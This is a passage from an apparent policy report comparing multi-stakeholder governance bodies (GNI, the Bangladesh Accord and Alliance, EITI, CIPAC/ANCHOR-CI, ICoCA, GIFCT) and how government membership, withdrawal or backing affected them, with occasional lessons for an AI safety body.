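Giving the US government a seat would not have helped. An official with access to the secret orders could not have shared them with the campaigners, and the government would have been helping to review its own conduct. Lawsuits did more to secure disclosure. Several companies asked the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance for permission to publish figures, and in January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let them report the number of orders in broad ranges. Such a body can coordinate public pressure for disclosure, but it takes a court or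 a legislature to lift a secrecy order. Auditors working for an AI safety body would face the same limit if a government classified its dealings with a developer.

### Growth, money and AI

The initiative began with 22 members and had 106 in 2024, counting companies, campaigning groups, academics and investors. Facebook joined in 2013 and a group of telephone and network companies in 2017. The first round of assessments covered three companies and the 2021–2022 round covered eleven, according to *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025). The current round, which began in July 2024, also includes Verizon, Zoom, the Wikimedia Foundation and MTN, an African phone company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

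The New York University business school's human rights centre resigned from the initiative in February 2016, while it was arranging to admit the telephone companies. Labowitz and Posner (2016) called the expansion premature in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*. They thought the initiative lacked the staff, money and shared vision it needed, and they wanted a credible and transparent way of evaluating companies first. The telephone companies have a strong claim to belong, because governments often order them to shut down whole networks. But it matters whether a body settles its criteria before it admits new members, as the NGOs in the Voluntary Principles had found when host governments joined first.

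Each company initially paid $100,000 a year. Companies still pay dues, and the initiative also raises money from foundations, including Ford and the Omidyar Network. Its charter allows it to seek money from governments too. Until 2024 it received funds from the US government's aid agency through a consortium led by Internews, a media charity. The initiative kept governments off its board while accepting some government money indirectly. The funding was for work on internet freedom in poor countries and gave the government no vote on Google's assessment, but it made the initiative's budget depend in part on a government whose surveillance it criticises.

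In 2024 the initiative also began charging companies for organising consultations with people affected by their work. This carries a different risk, because a body that assesses companies could become reluctant to upset paying customers.

The Global Network Initiative's work on AI mostly applies its original concern to a new technology. Its *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, from October 2025, sorts these interventions into five types: binding rules, softer guidance, investment, procurement and informal influence. In a summary for companies, the brief recommends involving AI safety staff when a company assesses a government demand, because the demand can affect the company's safety work. For example, a government might want a model to refuse political questions or help identify protesters, and the staff who maintain the model's safeguards would know how complying would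 affect those safeguards.

The initiative has also been asking member companies about AI during their assessments, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies*. In July 2026, it helped convene a meeting of 180 people on AI governance at the UN's Geneva offices (Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* (2026)). Policymakers attended, so the ban on government members evidently doesn't apply to its conferences.

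Its staff do not claim that voluntary bodies are enough. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports on discussions the organization co-hosted in February 2026, where participants complained that international AI safety arrangements had no binding enforcement and no independent institution to check whether anyone kept their commitments. Some also thought frontier risks were drawing attention away from harms people already suffered. A safety body made up of developers and their national governments would probably hear little of this second complaint.

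### Brands and unions sign a contract

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was stricter than any code discussed so far. More than 200 clothing companies, most of them European, signed it with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. Brands and unions had equal numbers on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. No government signed the contract, but states were indirectly involved because governments belong to the ILO alongside employers and unions.

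Engineers working for the Accord inspected each factory and published what they found. The factory then had to make repairs by set dates. The brands had to make sure the factory could afford the repairs, through the prices they paid, loans or other means. They also had to stop buying from any factory that still refused to make repairs after warnings. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe.

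The Accord covered about 1,600 factories with roughly two million workers, and its engineers found hazards in nearly all of them. The factories had completed about 85% of the repairs from the first inspections by mid-2018 and over 90% by 2020, though many had missed their original deadlines, some by years. Each repair counts equally in these percentages, whether it fixed a missing cable cover or a missing fire alarm. Expensive work, such as installing fire detection systems, took longest.

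The unions could enforce the contract against the brands. If the steering committee could not settle a dispute, either side could take it to binding arbitration, and then ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. In 2016 the two global federations brought cases against two brands, saying the brands had neither made suppliers fix hazards quickly enough nor helped them pay for the repairs. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases, and the brands' names stayed confidential.

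Both brands settled, the first in December 2017 on confidential terms and the second in January 2018 for $2.3 million. Of that, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, at most about $13,000 each. Full repairs to a large factory could cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the payment covered only part of the work. The cases mattered more for showing that the unions could bring them than for the money. The American unions that walked out of the White House talks in 1998 had not been offered a comparable way to bring claims.

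### A rival without unions

Most large American retailers refused to sign. Walmart, Gap and others worried about unlimited legal liability and founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Companies shared its board with outside experts, but unions could not take a member to arbitration.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, mostly European | Fewer than 30, mostly North American |
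| Governing body | Brands and unions in equal numbers, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | Companies and outside experts |
| Factories | About 1,600 | More than 600 |
| Who could enforce it | Unions as well as brands, through arbitration | The Alliance itself |
| Repairs reported complete | About 85% by mid-2018, over 90% by 2020 | 93% by the end of 2018 |

The Alliance did at least as well on these figures, and critics of legally binding codes can reasonably cite this. Both bodies published inspection reports and could cut off a factory's orders, and those powers may have mattered more to a factory owner than a contract between brands and unions.

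But the comparison is imperfect. Several hundred factories supplied members of both bodies, so some of the repairs credited to the Alliance may have resulted from the work of the Accord's engineers. The Alliance also worked with fewer factories, for a small group of very large buyers. Each body reported its own progress. In 2016 four campaigning groups compared the two sets of reports and accused the Alliance of describing factories as on track when important repairs were overdue. Those groups had signed the Accord as witnesses, so they were not neutral, but anyone could check the factory reports they relied on.

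An experiment in 84 factories provides better evidence that pressure from brands can improve safety. The economist Laura Boudreau worked on it with the Alliance. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, and the Alliance enforced this rule at a randomly chosen group of the factories. Those factories complied better with the law and improved slightly on measures of safety, and Boudreau found no sign that wages or jobs suffered. Because the factories were chosen at random, better management can't explain the difference, as it could in the studies of Responsible Care. But the experiment tested only one rule for a limited time and did not compare the Alliance with the Accord.

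The Bangladeshi government, with help from the International Labour Organization, ran a national programme for about 1,500 factories that neither private body covered. By early 2019, these factories had completed well under half of their repairs. They were often smaller and poorer, with no major foreign brand to press them or help them pay, so weak officials can't fully explain the gap. Still, the slow repairs gave the unions a strong reason to doubt that the state was ready to take over the Accord's work.

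### The order to leave

The Accord was due to end in May 2018, but brands and unions had agreed on a second one to run until a national regulator could take over. Many factory owners objected. They had paid for much of the repair work, often without getting higher prices from the brands, and they had no vote in a body that could stop their exports. Ministers complained that foreigners were running a parallel inspectorate. The owners also had political influence, because some of them sat in parliament.

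A factory owner whom the Accord had cut off went to court. In 2018 the High Court in Dhaka ordered the Accord to close its Bangladeshi operations by 30 November. The Accord appealed, and the Supreme Court postponed the deadline several times while the Accord's inspectors kept working under threat of closure. In May 2019 the Accord reached an agreement with the garment manufacturers' association, and the court let it stay for about another year on the condition that it then hand over to a new national body.

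That body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's Dhaka office and staff on 1 June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners each hold a third of the board seats, and the ministries hold none. The court case therefore left inspections under a private body, but it gave the owners a vote on inspections of their own factories, which the Accord had deliberately denied them.

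The Alliance had chosen to close at the end of 2018, so its members avoided that fight at first. Some of them set up a successor, Nirapon, to continue monitoring through local firms. In 2019 the High Court suspended Nirapon's work after a factory owner complained, and Nirapon moved its operations out of Bangladesh. The milder body, which had no union votes or arbitration, ran into much the same trouble as the stricter one.

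In September 2021, brands and unions rebuilt what they could outside the court's reach by signing the International Accord for Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry, which kept the brands' binding duties and the arbitration clause. A Bangladeshi judge can close an office in Dhaka but can't easily cancel a Swedish company's contract with a union federation in Switzerland. The council does the inspecting in Bangladesh. The agreement also allowed for expansion to other countries, and a programme in Pakistan began in 2023.

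### A state without a vote still has power

The Accord had always depended on states, because it needed European courts to make its promises enforceable and Bangladesh's permission to employ engineers and enter factories. Its founders had avoided giving a minister a veto over which factories the engineers would inspect and what they would publish. This independence mattered a great deal in the first years, but it did not protect the Accord against a court order. Similarly, the Global Network Initiative could refuse the US government a vote on an assessment but could not make it release a secret order.

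Making Bangladeshi factory owners and officials members from the start might have avoided some of the trouble, since with a vote they might have had less reason to go to court. But they might also have refused to make inspection reports public, and brands and unions could hardly have agreed on a contract with them in a few weeks. By the time the owners got their seats in 2020, factories had made most of the urgent repairs. That order of events had some merit, although nobody planned it. A founder who expects to need the state's consent later could plan this sequence by agreeing at the start when outsiders will get seats and which rules they won't be able to change.

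Both bodies kept governments out, but only the Accord moved quickly, so excluding governments does not by itself explain its speed. The Accord's founders signed a binding contract within weeks, and its engineers completed their first inspections in well under two years. The Global Network Initiative took eighteen months to draft its principles and more than five years after its launch to finish a full round of assessments. It reviewed its assessment process in 2020 and 2021, but the resulting changes did not take effect until 2024. The Accord had the easier subject, since engineers already understood building standards, while the Initiative's internet companies were arguing about free speech and privacy in every country where they did business.

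Both bodies gained credibility from the people they included. Because unions held half the votes, the Accord could better claim to speak for workers than the Fair Labor Association could when it started, and it could cite its repairs as results. It had less credibility with factory owners, who had to obey rules they had not helped to write. The Accord and the Alliance also missed many workers. New York University's human rights centre counted more than 7,000 garment factories and workshops in 2015, far more than the two bodies covered together. Many of those left out were small subcontractors with no direct link to a brand. A state can require every factory to be safe, including those that a contract with brands does not cover because they are not known suppliers.

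The Global Network Initiative has kept its independence and original purpose for eighteen years, even after two well-informed members left because they doubted its assessments. The Accord lost its inspectorate after seven years, though its successor contract still binds the brands, and the council it handed over to kept operating after Bangladesh's government fell in August 2024. The difference has much to do with the Accord's need for Bangladesh's permission to inspect factories there, whereas internet companies can meet and review one another's conduct almost anywhere.

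## What happens when a government withdraws?

Bangladesh obstructed the Accord from outside, but a government that supports a body can do as much harm by withdrawing that support. It can give up its membership, end the legal protection under which companies and officials meet, or cut off funding. The United States has done each of these since 2017, and the damage depended heavily on how much of the body had belonged to the government.

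### Membership: publishing oil and mining revenues

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) tries to make it harder for officials to steal what their country earns from oil, gas and mining. Jerbi recounts that Tony Blair, then British prime minister, proposed it at a UN summit in Johannesburg in 2002. Governments, companies and campaigners agreed on its principles in London the following year. A government that joins as an "implementing country" promises to disclose its own accounts. It sets up a national group of officials, companies and campaigners to decide together what to publish.

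In the basic check, companies list what they paid in taxes, royalties and fees, government agencies list what they received, and an independent administrator compares the two. Suppose three companies report paying $100 million, $60 million and $40 million, and the government reports receiving $97 million, $60 million and $28 million. The administrator then asks both sides about the missing $15 million. The first company's missing $3 million may have left its account in December and reached the treasury in January. The third company's missing $12 million may have gone to a regional authority that nobody had asked for figures, or it may have been stolen.

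This method misses some kinds of theft. If a company sells its oil to a sister company at half the market price and pays royalties on that price, the two sets of figures will still match. Publishing the figures also doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Jerbi cites a 2011 evaluation that found more transparency in EITI countries but no apparent improvement in accountability.

The United States endorsed EITI in 2004 but did not promise to apply it at home until 2011, according to YubaNet. Its national group met 21 times between February 2013 and February 2017. The group had little trouble with royalties from federal land, because the Interior Department collects them and could publish them company by company. Income tax was much harder because American law keeps tax returns confidential, so the tax authorities could confirm a company's figures only if the company agreed. Most of the companies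 the group approached reported their royalties, but only a minority disclosed their income tax. ExxonMobil and Chevron did not disclose theirs, although both had representatives in the group.

A federal rule might have solved this problem. A 2010 law, section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, required oil, gas and mining companies listed in the United States to publish what they paid to governments at home and abroad. In early 2017, Congress overturned the rule that would have put the law into practice (Simon, 2017, *US Backs Out Of Global Oil Anti-Corruption Effort*). In May, the interior secretary suspended all of his department's advisory groups, including the one for EITI. On 2 November, the department told EITI that the United States was withdrawing as an implementing country, with immediate effect.

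The letter said American law prevented the country from meeting parts of the EITI standard. Officials had earlier pointed to the Trade Secrets Act and tax reporting laws, according to WGBH (2017). These were real obstacles, but companies could have waived confidentiality, as many did in Britain. The administration had also just approved the repeal of a rule that would have forced much of the disclosure, so it is hard to accept the law as the whole explanation.

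The Interior Department's revenue data stayed online after the American group and its independent comparison of payments ended. Gould (2017), in *US Department of the Interior statement to the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, presented the withdrawal alongside a list of American achievements. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching government* reported that he regarded the data portal as possibly the biggest of these. The portal already covered revenues for 2013 to 2015 by company and commodity. The public could still see what the government said it had received, but campaigners no longer had a formal say in what it published.

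The US government also continued to support EITI in other countries, according to African Energy's *US withdraws from implementing EITI* (2017). In a statement published by EITI (2017), its chair, Fredrik Reinfeldt, called the decision to withdraw a "disappointing, backwards step" and said that resource-rich countries like the United States should lead by example.

Binding law later filled much of the gap. The EU, Britain and Canada already required many oil and mining companies to report payments to governments, including payments to the American government. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a weaker version of the repealed rule in December 2020, and companies began filing reports under it in 2024. The reports include federal income tax payments, which ExxonMobil and Chevron, as members of the voluntary group, had declined to disclose during its four years of meetings.

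Azerbaijan also left in 2017, for a different reason. It had been one of the first countries to meet all of EITI's requirements, but its government then froze the bank accounts of campaigning groups and prosecuted activists. The EITI board suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017 for not doing enough to correct this, and Azerbaijan quit the next day. It set up a national commission to continue publishing revenue figures. Leaving doesn't seem to have done it much harm, because in October the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a $500 million loan for a project to pipe its gas to Europe.

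EITI probably gained some credibility from Azerbaijan's exit, since it had enforced a rule against a prominent member. The American exit was more awkward, because other governments could ask why they should publish figures that companies in the United States were free to withhold. Neither exit stopped the work elsewhere. Jerbi counted 37 implementing countries in November 2012, and there are now more than 50. Many governments and companies share the costs, the secretariat is in Oslo, and no single country controls the board.

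### Legal protection: the infrastructure council

Private companies own roughly 90% of America's critical infrastructure, such as power lines, pipelines and banks, according to an industry witness quoted in Nextgov's *Top House cyber lawmaker to press DHS on key infrastructure group's shutdown* (2025). Officials may know that a foreign government is trying to break into power stations, while the companies know which equipment would fail. The two sides need to talk, but when outsiders jointly advise the federal government, the law normally requires the meetings to be open to the public.

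In March 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) to get around this. CIPAC was more a legal framework than an organisation. Each of 16 sectors had one council of companies and trade associations and one of government officials, and CIPAC allowed the two to meet in private and agree on joint recommendations. In its founding notice, the Department of Homeland Security (2006) quoted advisers who feared that public meetings would show America's enemies where to attack.

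The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), described the arrangement's limits in a guide for participants. The council could advise but not make rules, and a compliance official attended every meeting. Outside experts could inform the members but could not help them agree on advice. Participants were not allowed to use what they learned to win government contracts. Critics had wanted more openness from the start. In eWeek's *Council Calls for FACA Exemption*, Jon Devine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned that the exemption would let companies influence policy in secret and pointed out that it removed the duty to include a balance of viewpoints.

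CIPAC survived three changes of president. Its charter was fresh too, since the secretary had renewed it in September 2024, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Six months later a new secretary, Kristi Noem, ended it with effect from 7 March 2025, less than seven weeks after the inauguration. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) gave hardly any reason beyond the department's best interest. It also ended seven other bodies, including the AI Safety and Security Board, on which heads of AI companies had advised the department. (The Commerce Department's AI safety consortium was not on the list.)

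Some cooperation continued after the council ended. A regular call between industry groups from different sectors took place as usual a week later, according to Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025). Other forums for sharing threat information also continued, including ones run by the Energy Department and the National Security Agency. The industry councils had organised themselves and could still meet without officials, but they had lost a regular place to work out advice with the government.

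Industry groups protested at once. On 21 March, fifteen energy trade associations wrote to the government to ask for an alternative that kept the exemption. They argued that hostile states could otherwise learn about weaknesses from public meetings (ToxicDocs, 2025). Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told Congress that companies got more information from the government because CIPAC existed (CyberScoop, *Trade groups worry information sharing will worsen without critical infrastructure panel*). Several industry representatives later said that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials, according to Smart Cities Dive.

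This evidence comes from people who wanted the council back, and nobody can count the warnings that companies and officials did not exchange. Some insiders were glad to see it go. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, told Axios that its structure was fundamentally flawed and "not working at all", but he wanted the government to build a better council. More than a year passed without one.

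It is also unclear how much legal protection companies lost. Cybersecurity Dive reported that executives had relied on a liability provision in CIPAC, and other press accounts say CIPAC eased antitrust concerns. But CISA's guide doesn't mention liability or antitrust. It describes the exemption from open-meeting rules and warns that the public could still request records under freedom of information law. Some companies may have thought they had more protection than they did, but that belief made them willing to talk, and the government can't restore it just by reissuing the old text.

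### Companies organise themselves

In February 2026 nine large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and Southern Company, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Geller described it as partly a response to the government's retreat (*New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, 2026). The alliance grew out of an older group of banks, telephone companies and energy firms that already wanted to plan across sectors, so that group might have expanded anyway. By autumn the alliance had nearly 50 members (T&D World, *Cross-Industry Response*), and on 25 November it announced that chief executives from six more sectors had joined (Business News This Week, *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*).

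The alliance can choose its own projects without waiting for a department to approve a charter. One of its aims is to plan who decides what when a cyberattack coincides with a natural disaster. But Brian Harrell, a former infrastructure security official, told Geller that such groups lack the government's intelligence and the antitrust immunity that had "anchored their operations". The alliance's chairman agreed that it needed the government's help. The alliance chooses members with the resources to contribute, and consults small utilities without necessarily admitting them, so a town's water company may have less say in it than it had through its trade association in the old council.

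The government replaced CIPAC on 1 July 2026, nearly sixteen months after it ended, although an industry source had told Axios to expect a replacement within about three months. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) noted that government and industry had no formal framework for coordinating in the meantime, while Chinese hackers were seeking lasting access to American infrastructure. The new body, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), brings companies and all levels of government together to review threats and advise the department, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces new advisory body* (2026).

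ANCHOR-CI restores the exemption from open-meeting rules and is broader than CIPAC. Besides councils for single sectors, it allows councils for regions, for industries such as cloud computing that fit no one sector, and for problems that cross sectors. A former CISA employee argued in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that this corrects the old model's main flaw, because one faulty software product can now harm hospitals, pipelines and banks at once.

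Companies have given up some independence in exchange. They largely ran their own councils under CIPAC, but CISA must now approve the councils, their members and their leaders, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains. CISA's director can also appoint extra members. Smart Cities Dive reports that the new framework lacks the liability protection that industry associated with CIPAC, and that it expires every two years unless the department renews it. A government that restores its support after a gap can evidently ask for more control than before, because companies have by then experienced working without that support.

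The new framework is also as easy to end as the old one. Congress had allowed the department to create exempt committees but had never written CIPAC itself into law, so a secretary could end what a predecessor had created. CIPAC's supporters asked Congress to put parts of it into a statute. That would help, but statutes can also expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November.

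### Money: grants for labour rights abroad

On 26 March 2025 the US Labor Department cancelled all 69 remaining grants of its international labour bureau. They funded work in about 40 countries against child labour, forced labour and the abuse of migrant workers. The administration valued the grants at $577 million and claimed $237 million in savings, presumably the part it had not yet paid. If so, the recipients had already spent nearly 60% of the money on projects they could not finish.

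Few of these projects were multi-stakeholder initiatives, but many did work that company codes depend on and companies rarely pay for. A code that forbids child labour on cocoa farms, for example, depends on someone visiting the farms. The projects trained labour inspectors, helped workers make complaints, and looked for child labour in villages where foreign brands have no staff.

The International Labour Organization had to let go of about 200 people who worked on projects with American funding. Several recipients sued, including the Solidarity Center, which helps unions abroad and has close ties to the AFL-CIO. The labour bureau survived, and Congress still requires it to list goods made with child or forced labour. Importers can therefore still see which goods are suspect, but suppliers that want to fix the problem can get less help.

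No donor seems to have replaced the money on a comparable scale. Britain, an obvious candidate, had announced a large cut to its own aid budget a month earlier. Programmes with other income were better able to cope. The Fair Labor Association could rely on its members' dues. Better Work, a garment factory programme run by the ILO and the World Bank's private-sector arm, also charges factories and brands for its services, and it kept operating.

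Brands will pay such fees for work in factories that supply them, but they have less reason to pay for a labour inspector who visits every factory in a district, or for a union that may demand higher wages. When public money disappears, the programmes that companies find useful are the most likely to survive, and these may not be the ones that workers need most.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

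On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. Most were organisations of governments, but some had mixed membership. Both governments and companies belong to the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber defences, and to the 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy Compact, whose members aim to use clean electricity at every hour. The International Union for Conservation of Nature gives votes to both states and campaigning groups.

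None of these checks whether companies keep to a set of rules. EITI, the Voluntary Principles and the Kimberley Process do more checking, though EITI and the Kimberley Process mainly check governments. The order did not include any of the three. It's hard to tell whether officials chose to spare them, but the list did contain an intergovernmental forum on mining policy, so someone had evidently looked at that field. The three may have been left off because they are useful to American companies, and they also cost Washington very little.

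### Which bodies survived?

Like the infrastructure council, EITI and the labour projects, the Fair Labor Association and the German textile partnership lost public support.

| Body | Governments behind it | Own income | Who ran it | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITI | Many | Contributions from companies and member countries | A secretariat in Oslo | Continued in other countries |
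| CIPAC | One | None | The Department of Homeland Security | Ended, with a replacement after nearly 16 months |
| US-funded labour projects | Usually one | Little | Mostly the ILO and charities | Many stopped unfinished |
| German textile partnership | One | No company fees | A secretariat that the ministry paid for | Became a looser network |
| Fair Labor Association | One | Company dues from the start | Its own staff | Continued |

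An independent income seems to have mattered most when a government withdrew. The Fair Labor Association survived the federal cuts on its dues. The labour projects stopped even though their staff were outside government, because they depended on someone else for funding. A minister can't close a secretariat outside government by signing a notice, but the secretariat still needs money to operate.

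Having several governments as backers probably helped EITI when the United States partly withdrew in 2017. The United States stopped applying the standard at home but kept supporting EITI abroad. A body that lost its largest funder and its most powerful member at once might do much worse, even with a dozen other governments on its board.

CIPAC is an awkward comparison because it was mainly a legal permission, which the government could revoke. The company councils that had used it survived because companies had set them up and ran them. An AI safety body could divide roles the same way, with developers owning the organisation and a government adding only the legal cover for certain meetings. Losing that cover would still hurt, but the body would keep its staff, rules and members.

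Five cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Four involve the American government, and the same administration made two of the cuts within three weeks in March 2025. The features also tend to occur together, because a body backed by many governments is likely to need a separate secretariat and several sources of money. The sample is probably biased towards survivors too. People still write about EITI and the Fair Labor Association because they still exist, but a small initiative that lost its only grant ten years ago may have left only a defunct website.

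## What happens when governments back a body after it exists?

Most of the bodies that lost government support had relied on it from the start. A body that gains support later should have less to lose, and its founders can settle the first rules without waiting for officials. Governments have backed existing codes by making membership a condition of contracts for armed guards, taking advisory seats at a forum of internet companies, and issuing guidance on a safety check that DNA manufacturers had begun to make on their own. Only the contracts gave companies a reason to join whose financial value they could easily estimate.

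### Contracts for armed guards

In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected US diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. A year later Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross persuaded 17 states to endorse the Montreux Document, which sets out what international law already requires of governments that hire such companies. The document placed no duties on the companies, so the Swiss government paid for work on a second text. Anne-Marie Buzatu, whose Geneva research centre held the Swiss mandate, led the work from January 2009 to November 2010.

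Switzerland convened the talks that produced the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, so a government was involved from the start. In the code, companies promised to use force only in self-defence or to protect others, to vet and train their guards, and to report incidents. Governments later decided to buy from companies that followed it.

Signing was free, and hundreds of companies signed. In September 2013, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) replaced this system of promises. Governments, companies and civil society groups hold equal numbers of seats on its board. Joining required much more of companies than signing had. According to ICoCA (2020), they must pay an application fee and yearly dues, assess themselves every year and accept remote and in-person monitoring. Full members should also obtain certification within three years.

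| Date | Companies | What they had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 58 | The text of the code |
| September 2013 | 708 | The text of the code |
| Late 2013 | About 135 | Membership, with fees and monitoring |
| 2022 | Roughly 110 | The same, with certification for full members |
| November 2025 | 177 | The same, though 70 are affiliates |

The figure for 2022 is an estimate. ICoCA (2025) reports growth of nearly 18% a year since then, and working back from 177 at that rate gives about 108.

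About four in five of the 708 signatories stayed out when the association opened. That drop exaggerates the loss, because some signatories were tiny and signing had been free, so it had never shown much commitment. But anyone who judged the code by its signatories in 2012 would have badly overestimated it. The same caution applies to AI pledges that companies can sign without paying for an inspector.

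Several large buyers gave companies a reason to stay. UN guidelines from 2012 required armed security contractors to have signed the code. In August 2013, a month before the association's launch, the US State Department announced that it expected to require membership from bidders for its next worldwide contract to protect diplomats. The British Foreign Office also began asking for membership from companies guarding its staff in dangerous places. Swiss law went further and, since September 2015, has required companies based in Switzerland that provide security services abroad to join, whoever their customers are.

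When a government requires membership for its contracts, only companies that want those contracts gain a reason to join. Suppose that dues, audits and extra training cost a company $100,000 a year, and that a State Department contract open only to members would bring it $1 million a year in profit. Joining is worthwhile if the company has a slightly better than 10% chance of winning the contract. A company that guards shops in Lagos, whose customers have never heard of the code, would spend the same money and gain nothing. Buzatu's *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* presents clients' contracts as a new way of making international rules bind private companies, but they bind only companies that want those clients. Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, did not need certification to get work.

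Private customers now matter too. ICoCA credits its growth largely to clients that require certification in their purchasing rules. Its 82 non-voting observers include multinationals that hire many guards, and a working group of clients meets every quarter. Iraq has more member companies than any other country, whether counted by where companies are headquartered or where they operate. This fits ICoCA's explanation, because foreign governments and oil companies have bought so much security there. The association says most of the larger Iraqi security companies are now members.

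Part of the growth comes from affiliates, a lighter form of membership that carries no vote and no ICoCA certification. Of the 177 companies, 85 hold certificates, 22 are working towards them and 70 are affiliates. A customer that asks only whether a guard company "belongs to ICoCA" may therefore hire one that has no certification. A customer that wants a certified company has to require certification in the contract.

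It is harder to tell whether guards behave better. DCAF, the Geneva centre that led the drafting, credits the association with "measurably raising industry standards", but DCAF is partly judging its own work. In 2025 the association received nine complaints against security companies and terminated no memberships. This could mean that members behave well, the association prefers to correct them quietly, or victims in remote places do not know where to complain.

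In April 2024 UN human rights experts raised allegations of abuses at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where a certified company held the security contract. ICoCA staff visited in December, spoke to guards, managers, police and local people, and found no credible evidence against the company. But they had no authority to investigate the police, who also work around the mine. The contracts that bring guard companies into ICoCA give it no power over public forces. Oil companies had hoped to close the same gap by admitting governments to the Voluntary Principles.

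Governments also supplied 54% of the association's revenue in 2024, about 943,000 of 1.76 million Swiss francs, according to its accounts. Companies' dues and joining fees supplied 39%. The association spent 266,000 francs more than it received that year and ended it with enough reserves to cover about six weeks of spending. The American contribution fell from about 201,000 francs in 2023 to 108,000 in 2024, and the association does not list the United States among its government contributors for 2025. The United States remains a member and has a seat on the board.

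Losing the grant would hurt the body less than losing the contract condition, because companies might stop paying dues if the State Department no longer asked for membership. That risk is smaller because other buyers ask for membership too, so a company that also wanted to work for the UN or an oil company would still have a reason to belong.

### A database of terrorist videos

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, when British and European leaders were threatening to legislate if companies did not remove terrorist videos faster. Only companies belonged to it. Its main tool is a shared database of "hashes", which are digital fingerprints of images, videos and documents. Copies of the same picture have the same or similar fingerprints, and nobody can rebuild the picture from its fingerprint.

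Suppose a moderator at one company finds a video of an execution by the Islamic State group. The company calculates the video's hash, labels it and adds it to the database. When someone uploads the video to another member's service, that service calculates the file's hash and finds the match. The second company can then check the video and decide what to do under its own rules. A new entry does not automatically make any other company remove anything, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, nearly all images and videos.

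On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies to stop such material from spreading. The forum became central to these efforts, according to WITNESS (2020), which helps people film human rights abuses. In September 2019 the companies announced that they would make the forum an independent organisation with its own director and an advisory committee.

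Governments received seats on the committee but not on the board. GIFCT's *Governance* requires that officials be a minority of the committee, that none of them chair it, and that their governments belong to the Freedom Online Coalition. Canada, France, New Zealand, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands have seats, along with the European Union and a UN counter-terrorism body. The United States and Britain had seats in 2020 but are no longer listed. The United States has decided to leave the coalition, so it would not qualify now.

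Even this limited role divided campaigners. In February 2020 a group of NGOs wrote to the founding companies to say they would not apply for seats. They feared that their presence on the committee would be "window-dressing". In the letter, which APC published, they also warned of "extralegal censorship". A government that wants a video removed by law generally needs a statute that forbids it, and the person who posted it can go to court. But if an official persuades companies that the video is extremist, they can remove it under their own terms of service without a judge seeing the case, and one company's decision may spread to the others through the database.

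They repeated the objection in July, in Human Rights Watch's *Joint Letter to New Executive Director, Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2020). They also complained that the committee's structure put civil society at a disadvantage and did not focus enough on human rights.

GIFCT can answer much of this by pointing to its rules. Government officials advise, but companies decide what enters the database and what to remove. Only GIFCT staff and member companies that have signed an agreement can use the database, so a minister cannot add a video to it. GIFCT also publishes the categories it uses and requires every member to commit publicly to human rights. Excluding governments from the forum would not have stopped them from contacting Facebook directly.

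These are good answers to the fear that officials would control the database directly, but weaker answers to concerns about indirect influence and error. Outsiders cannot inspect the entries, and by the end of 2025 members had left feedback on only about 2% of them. Nearly all that feedback agreed with the entry, but members choose which entries to comment on, so those entries are not a random sample. About 92% of the hashes carry a label for the type of behaviour, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Identifying glorification takes much more judgement than identifying a direct threat, because a news report, a rebel's boast and a campaigner's evidence of a war crime may use the same footage.

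The categories have also grown. At first the database covered only groups on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and WITNESS complained that it therefore held only Islamist material. In 2019 the forum added videos that attackers make of their own crimes, and it later added manifestos and branded propaganda. These additions corrected a bias, and no government seems to have dictated them. But a body that starts with a narrow list agreed by governments can end up with broader criteria that no legislature has approved.

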